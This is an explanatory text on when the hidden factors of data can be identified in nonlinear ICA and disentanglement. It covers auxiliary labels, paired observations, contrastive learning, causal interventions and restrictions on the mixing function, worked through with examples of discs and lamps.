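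The whole expression is zero because z_i² is such a sum, and the second term is zero because z_i is also such a sum. The first term must therefore be zero, so z_i depends on a single rival coordinate. The second theorem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* extends this conclusion to other families with two or more smooth statistics, and the third covers families with a single non-monotonic statistic, such as z².

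If u shifts only the means of Gaussians, the single statistic is z itself, and the proof shows only that z = Aẑ + c. The data can't fully determine A in this case. Rotating two Gaussian factors with variance 1, together with their means, gives two other Gaussian factors with variance 1 and shifted means, so the rotated factors fit at every value of u. Adding more values of u doesn't help, and neither does linear ICA, because the factors are Gaussian in every segment.

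| What u changes | Statistics | Values of u needed by the theorem | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of Gaussians with fixed variance | z | n + 1 | A linear map and an offset |
| Variances of Gaussians with mean 0 | z² | n + 1 | Order and scale, including sign |
| Means and variances of Gaussians | z and z² | 2n + 1 | Order, scale and offset |

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* also shows that a VAE with unlimited data recovers the factors to the same extent if training reaches the best solution and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of z given x and u. The usual Gaussian encoder can generally only approximate this distribution when f is nonlinear.

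*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for models that don't generate x from factors. These models score a pair (x, u) by the dot product of learned features of x and learned features of u, much as the classifier in time-contrastive learning does. The paper shows that the features are unique up to a simple transformation.

### Two factors in three segments

Let size s and hue c be Gaussian with mean 0 in every segment, so that only their variances change between segments. A value of s = 2 means a disc two units larger than average. With n = 2 factors and k = 1 statistic each, nk + 1 = 3. The statistic is z², and its weight for a Gaussian with variance σ² is λ = −1/(2σ²).

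The table compares two sets of three segments. The last column gives the correlation between the two axes of the turned code, ((s + c)/√2, (c − s)/√2).

| Set and segment | Variances of s and c | λ for s and c | Correlation of turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, segment 1 | 1, 1 | −1/2, −1/2 | 0 |
| First set, segment 2 | 4, 1 | −1/8, −1/2 | −0.6 |
| First set, segment 3 | 1, 4 | −1/2, −1/8 | 0.6 |
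| Second set, segment 1 | 1, 1 | −1/2, −1/2 | 0 |
| Second set, segment 2 | 4, 4 | −1/8, −1/8 | 0 |
| Second set, segment 3 | 9, 9 | −1/18, −1/18 | 0 |

In the first set, the differences from segment 1 are (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8). As the columns of L they give a determinant of 9/64, so the matrix is invertible. The log-ratios are

log p(x | 2) − log p(x | 1) = (3/8)s² − log 2,
log p(x | 3) − log p(x | 1) = (3/8)c² − log 2.

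An image of a disc with s = 2 and c = 1 is about 2.2 times as common in segment 2 as in segment 1, and 0.73 times as common in segment 3 as in segment 1. If we knew the variances, we could use these two ratios to calculate s² = 4 and c² = 1. Without the variances, the theorem gives s² = a₁ŝ² + a₂ĉ² + d for any rival factors ŝ and ĉ.

The coefficients a₁ and a₂ can't both be non-zero. Differentiating with respect to ŝ and ĉ gives s ∂s/∂ŝ = a₁ŝ and s ∂s/∂ĉ = a₂ĉ. The left sides are zero wherever s = 0, which is a curve in the plane of ŝ and ĉ. If both coefficients were non-zero, ŝ and ĉ would both have to be zero along the entire curve, but they are both zero at only one point. So s depends on only one rival coordinate and must be a multiple of that coordinate. The same argument applies to c.

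The turned code shows why the segments must stay separate. The correlation between its axes is 0, −0.6 and 0.6 in the three segments, but if the segments are equally long, the pooled correlation is exactly 0. A learner that checks only the pooled correlation will therefore miss mixing that it could detect by checking each segment.

In the second set, the differences are (3/8, 3/8) and (4/9, 4/9), so the determinant is 0. Both log-ratios depend only on s² + c², so the third segment adds nothing to the second. The factors form a round cloud in each segment, and every rotation leaves all three clouds unchanged, as does a nonlinear swirl about the centre. These three segments therefore don't even guarantee recovery up to a linear map, although their distributions differ a great deal.

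### How many environments, and how different?

For ten factors with changing means and variances, the theorem requires 21 suitable values of u. A dataset with ten class labels could meet this condition for at most four such factors. Time segments can provide many more values, but they help only if the factors change in different ways. If all the variances rise and fall together, L remains singular no matter how long the recording is.

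Having nk + 1 values is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose two segments have variances (1, 1) and (4, 1). The log-ratio determines s up to scale and sign. At any fixed s, the rival hue must be an invertible function of c and Gaussian, with the same variance for every s, so it must equal c up to scale and sign. Two segments therefore identify both factors, although the theorem assumes three.

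This works because hue is the only factor whose variance stays the same across segments. If we add brightness b, another Gaussian factor with variance 1 in both segments, size is still identifiable, but any rotation of hue and brightness fits both segments perfectly. When some factors stay the same across segments, Hyvärinen and Morioka likewise claim to recover only the ones that change.

Real segments may also satisfy the condition too narrowly for it to be of much practical use. In a segment with variances 4 and 1, the turned axes have a correlation of −0.6, which a significance test at the 5 per cent level can detect with about a dozen images. With variances 4 and 3.8, the correlation is only about −0.03, and detecting it takes roughly 5,800 images. Even these figures assume that the learner has already undone the nonlinear mixing and only has to check the rotation.

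### How much data does recovery take?

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a preprint by a single author, proposes a formula for the number of samples N needed to keep the error 1 − MCC below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = Θ((n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)).

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, up to a constant multiple. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' distributions under any two different values of u. Halving the error would require four times as much data, and doubling the number of factors would require roughly twice as much. Jiang credits Lyu and Fu with the first finite-sample bounds for this kind of learning, in 2022, and claims a faster rate and a matching lower bound.

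There are good reasons not to rely on the formula yet. Identifiability depends on the segments differing in enough directions, but Δ measures only whether they differ. In the example with brightness, the factors are independent overall, as Jiang requires, and Δ is about 0.32, so the formula predicts an MCC close to 1 with enough data. However, a code that rotates hue and brightness by 45 degrees fits just as well and has an MCC of about 0.80. In the proof sketch, Jiang infers from Δ > 0 that the training loss rises in every direction away from the true solution, but in this example the loss is flat in the direction of the rotation.

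The argument for the lower bound also has a gap, at least as Jiang sketches it. Jiang takes a family of problems that share one mixing function but differ in the means of the factors, and shows that telling the problems apart takes many samples. But the inverse of the shared function recovers the factors perfectly in every problem, because shifts in the mean don't affect correlation. A learner could therefore score an MCC of 1 without knowing which problem it was given.

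Jiang reports that simulations closely matched the predicted effects of dimension and diversity, but they did not show the predicted effect of sample size, N. In theory the error shrinks as N to the power −0.5, so ten times as much data should cut it by 68 per cent. The best exponent across 15 configurations was −0.0014, which would cut it by only 0.3 per cent. Jiang attributes the difference to the difficulty of training neural networks in a limited number of steps. That may be right, but practitioners still have no tested rule for how much data to collect.

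### When factors stay dependent

Size and hue may still be dependent once the machine is known, for example if every machine tends to print its larger discs in redder colours. It then matters whether this dependence is the same for all values of u.

In the running example of *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the factors, called concepts, can depend on each other. Their density given u is proportional to q(z) exp(λ(u)·z), where q need not split into a product over the factors. Since q is the same for every u, it cancels from the log-ratio along with the Jacobian. If the vectors λ(u) − λ(u_0) span all n dimensions, the factors are identifiable up to a linear map and an offset, however strong the dependence in q is.

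The same cancellation works for other statistics. If the density is q(z) exp(Σ_i λ_i(u) z_i²), again with a shared q, the argument about squares from the three-segment example applies unchanged and recovers the factors up to order and scale. The linear ICA step in time-contrastive learning is less robust because it requires independent factors.

Dependence among the factors that changes with u is a more serious problem. If the factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and the model permits any covariance matrix in each segment, every invertible linear map of the factors gives another permitted model that fits equally well. The axes therefore can't be recovered from the data, however many segments there are. Recovering them requires some knowledge of how the dependence arises or changes, which interventions on individual factors can supply.

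Yi and colleagues aim to bring such cases under one scheme. In a concept modulation model, an observed attribute, such as the machine, selects a modulator, which sets the distribution of the concepts. The concepts then generate the observation. In the running example, λ(u) is the modulator. Yi and colleagues prove that if two models give the same distribution of observations for every attribute in the data, an invertible map connects their concepts. This map must turn one permitted mixing function into another, and permitted concept distributions into other permitted ones. Determining identifiability then means listing the maps that meet both conditions.

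The proof requires every attribute to allow the same range of concepts, so it wouldn't cover a machine that never prints large discs. The scheme also doesn't provide the list of surviving maps. Yi and colleagues recover known results for nonlinear ICA, causal models and several other cases by combining the scheme with the original papers' arguments. The scheme's main addition is a criterion for when agreement on the observed attributes guarantees agreement on new ones.

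The first set of segments gives a simple case. Suppose segment 2 is what happens when an operator turns on a switch that makes sizes more variable, and segment 3 is the result of a similar switch for hue. Nobody has tried both switches together. If their effects on the log-density add up, then

p(x | both) = p(x | 2) p(x | 3) / p(x | 1),

which describes discs with variances of 4 for both factors. One can calculate this from the observed distributions without recovering the factors at all. But the three segments fit equally well with a model in which the switches interact, so the prediction is only as good as the assumption that they don't.

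## Can pairs of observations or interventions replace labels?

A learner can use pairs of observations, such as neighbouring frames of a film, without labels for what changed between them. Suppose the two discs in every pair share either size or hue and differ in the other. Then, as in the film of the growing disc, only one axis of the straight code changes within each pair, while both axes of the turned code change. The assumption that one factor stays the same in each pair is therefore enough to rule out the turned code.

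### Pairs with unknown shared factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that single images without labels can't guarantee disentanglement. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a later paper led by Locatello, uses pairs of images instead. In its model, the first image is generated from d independent factors. The second image keeps the values of d − k randomly chosen factors and gets new values for the other k. The learner is given both images but not which factors they share.

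Their theorem guarantees recovery up to order and an invertible change to each axis, given unlimited data and four conditions:

1. The factors are continuous, and the new values have the same distribution as the old ones.
2. The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
3. The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
4. For each factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they keep fixed.

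The fourth condition separates single factors. Roughly, an axis that never changes when size and position stay fixed can depend only on size and position. If it also never changes when size and hue stay fixed, it can depend only on size.

This condition also limits k. Two sets of d − k factors can overlap in a single factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2, so with ten factors at least five must change. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover pairs in which only one of ten factors changes, though these seem to be the most informative pairs. One could probably extend the theorem to them by comparing more than two sets.

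The training algorithm is a modified β-VAE. For each pair, it does the following:

1. The encoder gives each image a Gaussian distribution on every axis.
2. The algorithm computes δ_i, the KL divergence between the two images' distributions on axis i.
3. It treats the d − k axes with the smallest δ_i as shared and replaces the two distributions on each of them with an average.
4. The decoder rebuilds both images from the resulting codes.

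One version averages the means and the variances. The other multiplies the two densities, which gives more weight to the more precise one.

Suppose two discs have size and hue (3, 1) and (4, 1), and k = 1. In the straight code, the algorithm averages the two hues, which are equal, so they stay the same. In the turned code, both axes change by the same amount, but the algorithm still has to average one of them. If it averages the second, the decoder draws discs with size and hue (3.25, 0.75) and (3.75, 1.25). Both reconstructions are wrong, so training pushes the encoder away from the turned code.

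When k is unknown, the algorithm averages every axis whose δ_i is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest δ_i. This rule can pick the wrong k even if the encoder is disentangled, although the team says it always finds the right one. With equal noise on all axes, δ_i grows with the square of the change. If size changes by 1 and position by 0.5, the δ_i for position is only a quarter of the δ_i for size, so the algorithm treats position as shared and averages away a real change. The team still found that the rule worked well in practice.

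They trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models, using four image datasets from the 2019 study and photographs of a robotic arm. To make a pair, they took the recorded factors of one image and drew new values for up to k of them, where k ranged from 1 to one less than the total number of factors. The adaptive models had consistently higher DCI disentanglement scores than the unsupervised ones, and remained competitive even when the team used the recorded factors to choose the best unsupervised models. Scores were higher when fewer factors changed. In most cases β = 1 worked best, which suggests that the improvement came from the pairs rather than from extra pressure towards a simple code.

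The pairs also helped with model selection, which had failed with the unsupervised methods. The team chose models by reconstruction error on pairs, without using recorded factors. However, the experiments favoured the method because the pairs came from the process that the model assumes, in which the factors are independent.

### What a given kind of pair guarantees

People who collect pairs often know what the images share. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such knowledge can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties of a model that generates images from a code. For an axis meant to represent size, these are:

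- *Consistency*: while this axis is fixed, the size of the disc never changes, whatever the other axes do.
- *Restrictiveness*: changing only this axis changes nothing but the size.

Pairs of discs that match in size guarantee consistency for size, but not restrictiveness. Suppose hue covers the full colour circle and all hues are equally common at every size. A model could draw a disc of size z_1 and hue z_1 + z_2, wrapping around the circle. Fixing z_1 fixes the size, but changing z_1 also changes the hue. The model still produces every hue equally often at every size, so its matched pairs have exactly the right distribution. Labelling every image with its size doesn't help either, because the model also reproduces the joint distribution of images and sizes.

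Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) had already described this problem in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, where they called it "reference ambiguity". In their example, each pair shows one car from two viewpoints, and all viewing angles between −180 and 180 degrees are equally likely. An encoder could store the angle v for one type of car and −v for the other. Changing the sign leaves the distribution of angles the same, so no number of such pairs can reveal the change. It can be detected by combining the viewpoint code of one car with the type code of the other, which produces a mirrored view.

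As printed, their general proof maps two equally likely viewpoints to the same code, so no decoder could reconstruct both images from that code. The conclusion still holds because swapping the two viewpoints for half of the cars gives a valid example.

Szabó and colleagues trained networks on about 3,000 car models seen from 24 viewpoints. On a white background, the networks always transferred the viewpoint correctly. With photographs as backgrounds, they did so more often than not. So the networks can succeed without a guarantee, but less reliably on harder images.

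Shu and colleagues give rules for combining several kinds of pairs. Consistency for one set of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the others. Consistency for two sets implies consistency for their overlap, and the same holds for restrictiveness. The model is fully disentangled if consistency holds for every factor, or if restrictiveness does. For the discs, pairs that match in size and pairs that match in hue are together enough. Unlike the theorem for unknown shared factors, these rules allow the factors to depend on each other, but the learner must know which kind of pair it is looking at. Recording which of two discs is larger guarantees consistency for size, as matching them by size does.

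To test the theory, Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each aimed at one property of one factor. Models generally scored best on the property they were trained for, but consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across all 864, even though neither implies the other and the training data guaranteed only one. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the networks' inductive biases, and they suspect it has misled researchers into crediting supervision for separation that came from those biases. When they trained with pairs for every factor, the mutual information gap was consistently high on all five of their datasets.

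Their framework also provides a way to score encoders without recorded factor values. The score is computed by dividing the average squared difference on the relevant axis for pairs that share a factor by the same average for random pairs, then subtracting the result from 1. For size-matched discs with independent factors of equal variance, the size axis of the straight code scores 1 and either axis of the turned code scores 0.5.

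### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which observations belong together. For an image x with a partner x̃ and M unrelated images x_1, …, x_M, the common InfoNCE loss is

−log [ exp(r(x)·r(x̃)/τ) / (exp(r(x)·r(x̃)/τ) + Σ_i exp(r(x)·r(x_i)/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when partners have similar codes and unrelated images don't.

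Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this training can recover the factors if partners follow a particular distribution. They assume that the factor vectors z spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and that the density of a partner z̃ is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃) for some constant κ. The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited unrelated images, minimising the loss amounts to fitting a model in which the density of a partner is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), where h is the map from true factors to the code.
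2. At the minimum, the model matches the true distribution, so h preserves all dot products up to a constant.
3. A map of the sphere that does this can only be a rotation or reflection, combined with a change of scale.

This is linear identifiability with the restriction that the linear map can't stretch one direction more than another. The learned code can still be a rotated version of the true factors.

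To identify single axes, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the sphere with a convex region such as a box, and make the density of a partner depend on a distance that rotation changes, such as the L¹ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes on all axes. When a disc grows by 1, the L¹ distance between its old and new positions is 1 in the straight code and 1.41 in the turned code, whereas the Euclidean distance is 1 in both. The turned code therefore gives the wrong probabilities for partners. If the loss uses the right distance, the encoder recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale.

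In simulations with ten factors, linear R² stayed above 0.98 even when the data violated the assumptions, but MCC was far more sensitive. With factors spread evenly over a box and partners at Gaussian distances, an encoder with unbounded output had an R² of 0.996 and an MCC of only 0.58. Restricting its output to a box raised the MCC to 0.998, presumably because a rotated copy of the factors' box would not fit inside it. Linear ICA could in principle also have removed the unbounded encoder's remaining mixing, since independent uniform factors are not Gaussian.

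In practice, partners are usually two altered copies of one photograph, made by cropping it or distorting its colours. Designers choose alterations that preserve some properties, such as the kind of object. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that all factors can vary between partners, so their theorem doesn't apply to this case.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors into content, which partners always share, and style, which may change. Style may depend on content, and factors may depend on each other within each group. The simplest form of the objective is

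E‖r(x) − r(x̃)‖² − H(r(x)),

where H is the entropy of the code, a measure of how widely it spreads. Minimising the squared distance removes style from the code, and maximising the entropy keeps all the content. With many unrelated images, InfoNCE approximates this objective. The theorem requires a smooth invertible mixing function, a density that is positive almost everywhere, a code with exactly as many axes as there are content factors, and some chance for every style factor to change.

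This recovers the content factors only as a block, so each axis may still mix several of them. The training pairs never differ in only part of the content, so they provide no basis for dividing the block further.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the code with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, R² was 0.07 when all the factors were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. In the second case, content alone predicts much of the style, so the higher R² doesn't necessarily mean that the code contains additional information about style.

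Results were less consistent on rendered images of seven kinds of object. When the team changed the object's and spotlight's positions directly in the renderer, a linear classifier could identify the object perfectly from the code. When they took small crops of the images instead, its accuracy was 0.14, chance level for seven classes, although the code captured the background hue perfectly. Adding colour distortion to the crops brought the accuracy back to 1.00, so the crops did contain enough information to identify the object. Without the distortion, the network seems to have matched paired images by background colour alone. The theorem rules out such shortcuts at the true minimum, but this training run evidently didn't reach it.

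### When factors cause one another

The theorem for unknown shared factors assumes that the factors are independent, which is false if changing one factor changes another. Suppose larger discs tend to have a lower hue, so that size is s = e_s and hue is c = −s + e_c, where e_s and e_c are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A method that looks for independent factors could return s and c + s, which are independent because c + s equals e_c. But an operator who wants to adjust the hue needs to know c.

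Interventions can separate the two. In a causal model, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a variable's direct causes are called its parents. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents and gives it a new distribution. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its parents without necessarily removing the dependence.

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove that when the mixing function and the causal relations are both linear, observational data and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify the variables and their causal graph. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention affects. If any variable lacks an intervention, a different model can sometimes fit the data equally well.

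In an example from their paper, applied here to the discs, the observations are x_1 = −2c + 2s and x_2 = 2c − s, and an intervention on size reduces the variance of size from 1 to ¼.

| Data | Covariance matrix, by rows | Its inverse, by rows |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | (20, −16), (−16, 13) | (3.25, 4), (4, 5) |
| Intervention on size | (8, −7), (−7, 6.25) | (6.25, 7), (7, 8) |

The difference between the two inverses is a matrix with 3 in every position. Its rank is 1, which happens when the affected variable has no parents; if the variable had parents, the rank would be 2. Both rows of the matrix are multiples of (1, 1), so the affected variable is a multiple of x_1 + x_2, which is s.

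Hue remains undetermined. For any number t, the variable c + ts equals (t − 1)s + e_c, and this relation to size is the same in both datasets, so every nonzero t gives a valid alternative to hue. If the operator now sets the hue at random, regardless of size, then the covariance of c + ts with s is t times the variance of s. The intervened variable must be independent of size, so t must be 0, which leaves only the true hue.

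A soft intervention may not determine t. If the operator only doubles e_c, then c + ts becomes (t − 1)s + 2e_c, and every value of t still fits. Squires and colleagues exclude such interventions. Even with the soft interventions they allow, they recover only which variables are upstream of which, not whether an influence is direct.

Squires and colleagues cite a 2005 result that d − 1 interventions are enough to determine the graph when all d variables are visible, and that some graphs require that many. When the variables are hidden, the worst case requires d interventions.

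### Interventions without linearity

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow any smooth invertible mixing function and place no parametric restrictions on the causal relations. For an arbitrary number of variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which two datasets involve the same variable, but not which variable it is.

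The proof again uses ratios of densities. Suppose two datasets come from perfect interventions that give z_i the densities p and p′. In the ratio of the two data densities, the Jacobian cancels as before, and so do the terms for all the other causal relations, which leaves only p(z_i)/p′(z_i). In a rival model, the same ratio must depend on a single rival variable. If the ratio always rises or always falls with z_i, as it does for two Gaussians that differ only in their means, then z_i is a function of that variable.

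Comparing one intervention with undisturbed data doesn't work as simply, because the undisturbed density of z_i depends on its parents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that for exactly two variables, undisturbed data and one intervention on each variable are still enough, provided that the old and new distributions don't happen to match each other too precisely. They argue that randomly chosen distributions should generally satisfy this condition.

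| Assumptions | Datasets sufficient for n variables | For n = 2 | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing and linear causal relations | n + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Nonparametric, two variables only | 3 | 3 | – |
| Nonparametric, any number of variables | 2n, in known pairs | 4 | 20 |

For two variables, the general nonparametric theorem requires four datasets, while the theorem for that case requires only three. The general theorem may also require more datasets than necessary when there are more variables. In an experiment with three variables, one intervention on each and a known causal order, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the variables approximately.

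Their main experiment simulated 50 systems of two variables and fitted models with different assumptions about the graph and the targets of the interventions. Only the model with the correct graph and targets had an MCC close to 1. It also fitted new data best in most cases, but not all, so choosing a model by its fit would sometimes mean choosing the wrong one.

Recovering only the graph takes fewer interventions. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) show that at most one intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the graph in a class of measurement models, even when the intervention targets and the number of hidden variables are unknown. For causal factors, the 2026 work on concept modulation models keeps the requirements of the earlier results it builds on.

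### What the information costs

Neighbouring video frames take the least effort to collect because they need no annotation, but nobody controls what changes between them, and causally related factors tend to change together. Altered copies of a photograph take almost as little effort, but someone must decide which changes leave the content intact, and the cropping experiment shows how easily this can go wrong. Two cameras side by side automatically produce pairs that differ only in viewpoint. For most other factors, a person has to match or compare the images, though judging which of two objects is larger is easier than measuring both.

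Incomplete annotation can also hurt performance. In the experiments for *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, giving an older method a label for which factor had changed generally improved its performance if only that factor had changed, but made it worse if others had changed too.

Interventions don't require matched observations. This matters in biology, where measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so it can't be measured again. But an experimenter must be able to act on one hidden variable at a time before knowing what the hidden variables are. If each dataset comes from cells exposed to a different small molecule, the linear theorem requires every molecule to completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. Squires and colleagues don't expect all molecules to be so selective, so they suggest keeping only those that are and provide a statistical test of whether the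 data are consistent with single targets.

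## What can be recovered from unlabelled data alone?

Many datasets have no labels, pairs or interventions, but single observations can still identify the factors if there is a reason to rule out most mixing functions. In the impossibility theorem, the alternatives to the true mixing function f have the form f ∘ v, where v mixes the factors without changing their distribution. A learner can reject f ∘ v if f is known to have a property that f ∘ v lacks. Linear ICA uses linearity in this way. Other properties allow f to be nonlinear, but each excludes many realistic images.

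### Mixing functions that preserve lengths or angles

A local isometry preserves the length of every short path, as when someone rolls up a sheet of paper without stretching it. The columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and have length 1. Daniella Horan, Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss studied this class in 2021. If f and a rival are both isometries and produce the same images, the map from the true factors to the rival's factors applies one isometry and then the inverse of the other, so it also preserves lengths. On a connected region of flat space, only rotations, reflections and shifts do this. No nonlinear ambiguity remains, and independence then fixes the rotation as in linear ICA, provided that at most one factor is Gaussian. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Independence* that without such statistical assumptions, isometries identify the factors only up to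 a linear map and a shift.

The disc images do not meet this condition. Suppose the disc has a soft rim and every hue differs equally from the grey background. Growing the disc changes only the rim pixels, whose number is proportional to the radius. Changing its hue changes all its pixels, whose number is proportional to the radius squared. The length of a Jacobian column is the square root of a sum of squares over pixels, so doubling the radius multiplies the length of the growth column by about 1.4 and that of the hue column by 2. No rescaling of the hue axis can keep its column at length 1 for every disc size.

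A conformal map preserves angles but may stretch some regions more than others. At each point, the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and equally long, though their length may vary between points. The discs can satisfy this condition, because rescaling the size axis can make the growth column as long as the hue column at every point.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that conformal mixing of three or more independent factors is identifiable up to order, sign, shift and one common scale. The result requires that at most one factor is Gaussian and that each has a reasonably smooth density on some interval. They prove the same for two factors with bounded ranges, a case in which Hyvärinen and Pajunen had left a rotation undetermined. A corollary for three or more factors also allows a separate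 nonlinear rescaling of each factor, but the factors are then identifiable only up to such rescalings as well.

However, few maps are conformal. By a theorem of Joseph Liouville, if there are at least three factors and equally many observed coordinates, every conformal map combines a shift, a rotation or reflection, a change of scale and at most one inversion (which sends x to x/|x|²). Most nonlinear mixing does not take this form. There are many more conformal maps when the observations have more coordinates than there are factors, as images do, and the identifiability theorem also covers that case.

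Preserving volume is a far weaker requirement than conformality. With ten factors, it puts one constraint on the Jacobian at each point, while conformality puts 54. Buchholz and colleagues compare conformal maps to moving a solid, which one can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to moving a fluid, which one can also stir. They prove that for any volume-preserving mixing, a large family of other volume-preserving mixings produces the same data distribution. This holds for any source density that is twice differentiable with a bounded gradient, even if the density is known.

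### Perpendicular columns

In 2021, Luigi Gresele and colleagues proposed an intermediate condition called independent mechanism analysis. It draws on the idea from causality research that each factor should influence the data in its own way, without being adjusted to the others. They expressed this by requiring the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular, while allowing them to have any length. The discs meet this condition without rescaling, and the diagonal noise of an ordinary VAE pushes its decoder towards it.

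Requiring perpendicular columns rules out the solutions from Darmois's construction. With two coordinates, that construction computes y_1 from x_1 alone, so when it is inverted, x_1 depends only on y_1. The columns of the inverse's Jacobian are then (p, q) and (0, r), where p and r are non-zero. They are perpendicular only if qr = 0, so q must be zero, which means x_2 cannot depend on y_1. The solution is therefore allowed only if the observations were never mixed. Buchholz and colleagues show that perpendicular columns also exclude families of swirls that start at no rotation and increase smoothly.

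Requiring the factors to be independent and to move the observations in perpendicular directions can still leave more than one solution. Suppose the observations are positions of a spot, scattered in a round Gaussian cloud. The spot's horizontal and vertical coordinates meet both requirements, but so do its distance and direction from the centre. A learner could return either pair, and each factor in one pair depends on both factors in the other. Buchholz and colleagues construct alternative solutions of this kind for every smooth distribution that looks the same after any rotation.

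They regard these cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical ones are identifiable, but they prove only a local result. No gradual deformation can change the true mixing function while keeping the columns perpendicular, the data distribution the same and the function fixed near the edge of the factors' range. This rules out alternatives that can be reached gradually in this way, but there could be others. For linear maps that stretch each factor by a random amount and then rotate the result, the local result holds without the condition at the edge.

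The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* goes much further, claiming a first full identifiability result for "strongly nonlinear mixtures" without auxiliary variables. It gives perpendicular columns as an example of a sufficient assumption. But if independence and perpendicular columns are the only conditions, the spot is a counterexample. Requiring strong nonlinearity does not exclude it, because the map from distance and direction to position is strongly nonlinear. A full theorem would need a further assumption that rules out round distributions. Buchholz and colleagues were still treating full recovery as a conjecture.

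In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) rely mainly on sparsity instead. They describe the 2021 work as ruling out particular alternative solutions "without an identifiability result". In their experiments, however, its penalty recovered the factors much better than an unrestricted model did.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a related theorem, which assumes that the factors' influences are independent in a non-statistical sense and that the Jacobian determinant splits into one term per factor. During training, the learned encoder must have perpendicular Jacobian columns of equal length. This condition restricts which data the theorem can cover, although Zheng and colleagues say it does not restrict the true process because it applies only to the learned model. The learned model must also fit the data perfectly, and by Liouville's theorem very few maps that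 meet the condition exist for three or more factors.

### Two lamps and five pixels

Another approach is to examine which pixels each factor affects. Suppose two lamps light a row of five pixels. Lamp a lights pixels 1 to 3 and lamp b lights pixels 3 to 5, so the image is x = (a, a, a + b, b, b). The table gives each pixel's row of the decoder's Jacobian for three codes: the straight code (a, b), the turned code ((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2) and a sheared code (a + b, b).

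| Pixel | Straight | Turned | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Non-zero entries | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Each of the four pixels that only one lamp lights has one non-zero entry in the straight code. It gains a second in the turned code, because changing either axis changes both lamps. Pixel 3 loses a non-zero entry because one axis brightens one lamp as much as it dims the other, which leaves the pixel unchanged. The rotation therefore adds three non-zero entries overall.

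The same count works for any two factors. Let A and B be the numbers of pixels that only the first or only the second factor affects, and let S be the number that both affect. The straight code's Jacobian has A + B + 2S non-zero entries. If both columns of a rival code's Jacobian blend the two factors, it has at least 2A + 2B + S, because blending can remove one of a shared pixel's two entries but not both. If only one column blends them, the minimum is 2A + B + S or A + 2B + S, depending on the column. The straight code is therefore certain to be the sparsest if A and B are both greater than S, which means that each factor shares fewer than half of its pixels with the other. Matthes and colleagues give the same threshold.

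Beyond that threshold, the sparser code can be the wrong one. If the lamps move closer together and the image becomes (a, a + b, a + b, b), the straight code still has six non-zero entries, but the sheared code has only five.

This argument does not depend on the distribution of the brightnesses, so it also works for the Gaussian sources that linear ICA cannot separate. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, sparsity makes such sources identifiable in a linear mixture.

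### Structural sparsity

For nonlinear mixing, Zheng and colleagues assume structural sparsity, which means that each factor is the only one that affects every coordinate in some set of observed coordinates. For example, if one pixel depends on size and hue and another on size and position, size is the only factor that affects both, so it meets the condition even though neither pixel depends on size alone. Under this assumption, the learner recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one, if it finds a decoder that fits the data perfectly and whose Jacobian has no more non-zero positions than the true one.

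The theorem also requires each pixel's row of the Jacobian to vary enough, across different settings of the factors, to span all the factors that affect that pixel. This excludes cancellations like those in the closely spaced lamps. A pixel equal to a + b fails the condition because its row is always (1, 1). When the condition holds, two factors each need only one pixel that the other doesn't affect, no matter how many pixels they share.

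Their main theorem assumes as many observed coordinates as factors. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extends it to data with more coordinates than factors. This makes the condition easier to meet, because a few suitable pixels among millions are enough.

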